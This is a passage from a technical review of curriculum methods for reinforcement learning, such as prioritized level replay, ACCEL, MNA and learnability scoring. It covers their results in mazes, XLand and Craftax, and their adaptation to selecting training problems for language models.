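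After 10,000 updates, TRACED's students solved 66% of attempts across 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for Robust PLR. On 51×51 mazes the rates were 27% for TRACED and 9% for ACCEL, and on 100×100 mazes they were 10% and 1%. In BipedalWalker, the mean return was 90 for TRACED and 50 for ACCEL. The maze result is mainly a gain in speed, since Robust PLR reached 65% after 20,000 updates. TRACED has no score at 20,000 updates because its results and ACCEL's both oscillated in a longer trial run. In multi-robot JaxNav, TRACED did about as well as SFL without SFL's extra play, but this comparison used only three runs.

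Most of the improvement came from the prediction error. In a five-run comparison, adding it to ACCEL raised the mean solved rate from 0.49 to 0.65, while adding only co-learnability lowered it to 0.40. Adding both raised it to 0.70. These gains don't show that the new score is closer to true regret. A high prediction error also marks a level as unfamiliar, and practice on unfamiliar levels may help even if the score is no closer to regret. The paper's proof gives a tighter upper limit on the estimate's error, but the actual error may not be smaller.

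Mead and colleagues started from what a hard level looks like to the student. Positive value loss depends on pleasant surprises and MaxMC on at least one very good attempt, and hard levels seldom produce either. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures promising positions that the student wasted. Over a stretch of n steps it is

(highest value forecast during the stretch) − (value forecast at its end)

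with discounting, and with any reward collected on the way added to each forecast. Suppose a student comes within sight of the goal and forecasts 0.8, then turns away and forecasts 0.3. If the first forecast was accurate, a better policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the student has thrown away about 0.5. MNA averages these gaps over the episode and over different values of n. Because the student may also be too optimistic about an impossible level, MNA gives a score of zero to any level that it has never solved.

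Mead and colleagues also replaced the random generator. In their method, DEGen, a teacher network builds the level while the student explores it. Whenever a blank square comes into the student's 5×5 view, the teacher decides what to put there. This lets the teacher receive a reward for each part of the level, whereas PAIRED's teacher has to wait until the whole level is finished. They tested both ideas on 13×13 mazes, first ordinary ones and then a version whose test mazes require the student to fetch a key and unlock a door. The figures are mean solve rates over eight runs.

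| Method | Score | Ordinary mazes | Key and door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| PLR | Positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SFL | Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DEGen | MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 |

On the mazes with a key and door, PLR with either of its usual scores did much worse than training on random levels. When only the score was changed, to MNA, PLR did much better than random training. This is probably the clearest evidence that the usual regret estimates can do harm and that the replay method can work well with a better one.

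DEGen's own advantage appears only in larger mazes. With 17×17 training mazes, DEGen and PLR with MNA scored about the same, 0.78 and 0.77. At 21×21, DEGen scored 0.80, PLR 0.43 and ACCEL 0.31, because random generation seldom produced a maze in which the key mattered. DEGen also takes longer to train, about 26 hours per run compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL.

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, however, MaxMC beat MNA in both PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL with MaxMC did best, succeeding in about half of its attempts on 20 test puzzles, while SFL succeeded in about 2%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues think that many of the solvable ones are already hard, so a score that favors difficult levels helps less. This evidence suggests that misestimated regret is still a fundamental challenge for the field, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes it.

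### Narrow tests

Much of the evidence for Robust PLR and ACCEL comes from mazes, two-dimensional walking and car racing. Researchers often score the maze agents on a dozen or fewer hand-designed layouts, which Rutherford and colleagues criticize as arbitrary. These layouts also don't test the main promise of minimax regret, that the student will cope with the worst solvable levels.

Their alternative starts with 10,000 random levels, all solvable. Each trained agent plays every level ten times, and the researchers select the α% on which that agent did worst, so the selected levels can differ between agents. With α = 1, they select 100 levels. The agent then plays those levels again, and only the new attempts count, because some levels land in the worst 1% through bad luck.

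On MiniGrid, most methods tied on the hand-designed mazes, and every method solved about 99% or more of the random ones. SFL did significantly better than the rest on the worst levels, but its lead over Robust PLR was small when Rutherford and colleagues compared the two level by level. SFL's agents reliably solved 94 mazes that Robust PLR's did not, and the reverse was true of 78 mazes. On mazes with at most 30 walls, half the usual limit, all the methods performed similarly.

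The worst-case measure uses levels from the same generator as the training levels, so it cannot test how an agent copes with kinds of level that the generator rarely or never makes. Hand-designed mazes do test that, though only in a few cases, so it makes sense to report both. The worst-case measure also requires a way to check that a level is solvable, which is easy in a maze but may not be in a richer environment.

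Neither measure helps if the domain is too narrow. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and found that regret-based methods generally beat traditional baselines. That is encouraging, but a small change to the task can reverse a ranking. PLR with MaxMC beat domain randomisation by 7 percentage points on ordinary mazes but lost to it by 23 on the key-and-door mazes.

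## Were the methods taken up in larger open-ended systems, and do they scale?

A student eventually learns all it can from a maze generator, however well a method chooses among the mazes. Open-endedness researchers want artificial systems that never run out of novelty, as biological evolution and human technology seem to do. Jiang points out in his thesis that novelty alone is too loose a standard, since even the set of all real numbers is technically open-ended. He suggests tying novelty to tasks at the edge of the learner's abilities, which are the tasks PLR and its successors try to provide.

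### Jiang's case for open-endedness

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued that the main limit on AI systems was shifting from how well they learn to what data they learn from. A fixed dataset leaves things out and goes out of date, and a fixed simulator offers only the situations its designers built in. To keep improving, a system therefore has to keep finding new data it can learn from.

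A system has to seek out data on which it does badly, because just collecting more data can trap it in a loop. The essay gives the example of a virtual assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often and retrains on the pages it collects there, until it no longer looks at other shops that may be cheaper.

The essay turns this into a score for candidate training environments:

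learning potential + difference from environments already found − distance from tasks that matter to people

Jiang and colleagues proposed a score with three terms to guide the search for training environments. The first term is learning potential, which could be measured by regret. The second keeps the search from concentrating on one kind of challenge. The third, called grounding, keeps it from drifting into worlds of no practical use, since even an expert Minecraft agent can't drive a car. They offered no algorithm for maximising this score, and they conceded that UED research had so far stayed inside static simulators, whose settings vary only within a fixed range. In his thesis, Jiang makes the same criticism of his own test environments.

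### PLR in DeepMind's AdA

The main test of PLR at a larger scale is DeepMind's AdA agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023). Its world, XLand 2.0, is a 3D simulation whose goals and rules combine into more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory between them, which lets it improve without further training. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players.

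Bauer and colleagues chose the training tasks with a modified Robust PLR, which keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks. At each draw, the algorithm has a 20% chance of picking an archived task for the agent to train on. Otherwise it scores a random new task, which replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if its score is higher.

The scoring needed more work, because the trials vary in length and each task allows between one and six of them. The score is the size of the agent's one-step prediction error, averaged over the steps of a trial so that long trials gain no advantage. Only the last trial counts. In earlier trials the agent is still experimenting, so large errors there do not mean that it plays badly. Last-trial errors also tend to be larger when there are fewer trials, and the algorithm corrects for this by standardising the score:

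fₖ = (f̃ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here f̃ₖ is the average error in the last trial, k, and μₖ and σₖ are the running mean and standard deviation of that error across tasks. If the average error is 0.3 on a one-trial task, where the mean is also 0.3, the score is 0. If the error is 0.2 on a five-trial task, where the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the score is 2, so the second task has priority despite its smaller error.

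AdA's prediction-error score resembles the original PLR's, which Robust PLR had replaced. Bauer and colleagues also tried two scores based on the agent's internal model of its environment, but chose prediction error because it gave the best final results. AdA follows Robust PLR in training only on replayed tasks, but doesn't use either of Robust PLR's usual regret estimates.

They compared PLR with uniform sampling and with no-op filtering, which extends an earlier DeepMind method. In no-op filtering, the agent and a policy that does nothing each play every new task ten times. The task is accepted if the agent's scores vary, differ enough from those of the idle policy and are not already too high. Both methods strongly outperformed uniform sampling. PLR also outperformed no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many trials. For the same amount of computation, no-op filtering was slightly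 ahead early in training, but PLR overtook it later.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the low variation they saw between runs. That justification is probably adequate for the large advantage over uniform sampling, but less so for the gap between the two curricula.

The comparison also gives little evidence of how PLR's advantage changes with scale, because the experiments on model size (from 41 million to 533 million parameters), memory length and the number of training tasks all used no-op filtering. Increasing each of the three helped.

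AdA's main agents trained with PLR, but they also had a transformer memory and began by imitating a smaller trained agent, a step called distillation. In a two-player experiment that used PLR throughout, choosing good tasks was not enough to make the largest model learn well. Without distillation, it did much worse than a model whose transformer was about a tenth of the size. With distillation, it clearly did better than the smaller model.

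Jiang's collaborators contributed to AdA, so its use of PLR is not an independent endorsement. Jiang is not an author, but Rocktäschel gave the project strategic advice, and Parker-Holder, who co-wrote the Robust PLR and ACCEL papers, was one of six people credited with curriculum research. Rocktäschel had started UCL DARK, the University College London lab where Jiang recalls being the only student in his first year. The two-player version of AdA also followed MAESTRO, another paper from these collaborators, in selecting co-players along with tasks. People who already knew the algorithms may well have brought them to DeepMind.

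### Generated environments

Jiang helped extend PLR to settings where a neural network replaces part of the training process. One method, WAKER, trains a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, and selects the environments where those predictions are worst. Jiang explains that this also limits regret, because the largest regret of an agent trained inside the world model is at most a constant times the model's largest prediction error. Another method, GROOVE, uses PLR to choose mazes for training a reinforcement learning algorithm that is itself partly learned. Because Jiang co-wrote both papers, they don't show that others adopted PLR.

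Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, ran PLR entirely inside a world model. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on recorded play from seven Procgen games, then trained the agent inside the model's predictions without using the real games. Each "level" is a starting frame from the recordings plus a number of steps to imagine. Half the time, the algorithm replays a stored level, using positive value loss as the score. The rest of the time, it tries a random starting frame and length.

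Güzel and colleagues report that their agents did better on unseen levels than those trained with the leading alternatives. PLR's sampling method needed little change, but its choices are limited because every imagined episode has to begin from a situation in the recordings. The score, positive value loss, might also favour mistakes in the world model, because it rises when the model wrongly predicts a reward that the agent did not expect. Rocktäschel, Parker-Holder and Foerster co-wrote both this paper and the Robust PLR paper, so this is another case where the work shares people as well as an algorithm.

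*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) is better evidence of outside adoption. The three researchers work at Imperial College London, and none of them co-wrote the PLR, Robust PLR or ACCEL papers. Their agent plays Craftax, a survival game in which it must gather materials and make tools before it can fight stronger enemies deeper underground. A language model writes new levels as Python code. The code can place resources, give the agent equipment, change the rules of combat and set a goal.

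The algorithm bases each new level on an earlier one that the agent completes at least half the time, provided the agent completes any variants of it less than a quarter of the time. The language model receives a description of the earlier level and the agent's success rates, then writes the new level. The agent trains on a mixture of the real game, new levels and old ones. The algorithm selects the old levels with PLR's formula, but uses learnability as the score.

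The table gives the mean return on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds.

| Training method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Level to build on chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Language model sets goals only | 42.82 |
| No curriculum | 41.59 |
| Language model sees neither earlier level nor agent's results | 41.12 |

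Agents trained with the full method also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while every baseline scored zero on both.

PLR on its own did no better than having no curriculum, and neither did SFL or domain randomisation. The setting was hard for PLR because it could choose only among random seeds, which change Craftax's terrain but not the skills the game demands. In the version shown in the table's last row, PLR still selected old levels for replay, but the language model wrote new ones without knowing what the agent could do, and the gain disappeared. Most of the improvement seems to come from writing levels that suit the agent, but Mitsides and colleagues did not test their method without PLR's sampling rule, so the rule's share is unknown.

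OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system by Faldor, Cully, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, also has language models write environments as code. Mitsides and colleagues describe it as searching for environments that are individually interesting and learnable, without arranging them into a sustained curriculum. Clune co-created POET, which inspired ACCEL, and later examined Jiang's thesis. OMNI-EPIC is therefore better understood as related work that shares some origins with Jiang's research than as an adoption of PLR.

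### Choosing problems for language models

Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts each question several times, and the training algorithm reinforces the better attempts. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the question provides no training signal for common algorithms such as GRPO. The same problem arose in PLR with mazes that were too easy or too hard. Jiang named language models as a promising application in 2023.

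*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects training questions by learnability. The method samples a pool of questions, usually four times as many as it needs, and has the model attempt each one eight times. It then trains on those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a question. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, this raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points and reached the original method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. In one setting, the extra attempts lengthened a training step from 220 seconds to 280.

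Foster and colleagues explicitly connect their work to UED, and Foerster is again a co-author. However, their algorithm is much closer to SFL than to PLR, since it has no estimate of regret, no staleness term and no store of questions to replay. It therefore builds on the wider research programme that Jiang helped develop, but does not use his methods.

The resemblance is much stronger in *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models on puzzles from programs that can generate endless examples. A level is a setting of the program, such as how many numbers the model must combine in an arithmetic puzzle and how large they can be. The method keeps a store of levels, ranks them by estimated regret plus staleness and favours those near the top. It also mixes in random levels and, like ACCEL, makes small random changes to stored ones. Unlike Robust PLR, it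 trains on the new random levels too.

Its regret estimate for a problem with s successes in n attempts is

1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

With one success in eight attempts, the estimate is 0.875, and with four it is 0.5. Learnability ranks these in the opposite order, at about 0.11 and 0.25. The estimate needs no value forecasts, and it requires no extra attempts because the training algorithm already makes repeated ones. This removes one of the main weaknesses of PLR's usual scores. But a similar score did worse than learnability in Rutherford and colleagues' XLand-MiniGrid experiment, so the estimate's success here may not carry over to other domains.

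The method outperformed domain randomisation, adaptive sampling and training on a fixed set of problems across five kinds of puzzle and three families of language model. The largest reported gap was 71.8 against 33.3, in a long run on one task. Faro and colleagues cite Jiang's work and the ACCEL paper as earlier research on navigation and control, but they do not present their algorithm as a version of either. Some influence is likely because the parts are similar, but the only link the paper documents is the citation.

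### Can random search keep up?

Jiang concedes in his thesis that PLR and Robust PLR amount to random search because they rely on a random generator, and that useful levels can become much rarer as the space of possible levels grows. If a useful level needs three independent features, each of which appears in one random level out of ten, about one level in 1,000 will have all three. If it needs six, about one in a million will have them all. The student has to play each candidate level before the algorithm can score it.

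AdA does not fully answer this objection, because PLR never searched its whole space of more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Bauer and colleagues drew a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance, using a generator that gave each single-player task a chain of one to four rules leading to its goal. This design probably made useful tasks far more common than they would be among arbitrary combinations of rules. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion improved test scores, although those runs used no-op filtering rather than PLR. A large space is not a problem if enough of its random levels are worth training on.

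That condition becomes harder to meet as the student improves. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues had to double the pool of candidates to find enough that their language model could still learn from as it approached 95% accuracy on its training questions. In the larger key-and-door mazes of Mead and colleagues, PLR fell far behind a generator that learned to build useful levels. In Craftax, no seed could produce an easier version of a late-game fight.

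The objection is therefore strong against PLR's random generator but much weaker against level replay. *Frontier Learning* and *Dreaming in Code* both store levels and return to the promising ones, but they find many of their new levels by mutation or with a language model. Faro and colleagues credit regret-guided mutation for their method's continued progress. ACCEL had already combined level replay with mutation in 2022.

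A better generator does not make a system open-ended. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that their language model can rearrange Craftax but cannot invent mechanics that the game engine lacks. XLand has a similar limit. By the standard of Jiang's 2022 essay, both are still static simulators, though much richer than a maze.

Moving from simulators to the real world raises a further problem, because a curriculum that concentrates on hard cases can teach the student that they are common. In one of Jiang's examples, a car trains on tracks with invisible patches of ice. Ice is rare in the conditions the car will eventually face, so if it always expects ice, it will drive too cautiously. Jiang's remedy, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose the tracks but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step, it simulates the outcome using the probability of ice given its true frequency and what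 the car has observed so far.

With realistic amounts of ice, SAMPLR's mean return was 616, compared with 581 for domain randomisation and 543 for Robust PLR. With ice on 40% of the track, the mean returns were 195, 95 and 43. But SAMPLR needs to know the true odds of ice, and in this experiment it also had a second, perfect copy of the simulator. Jiang noted in 2023 that researchers had demonstrated UED's gains in robustness only in simulation.
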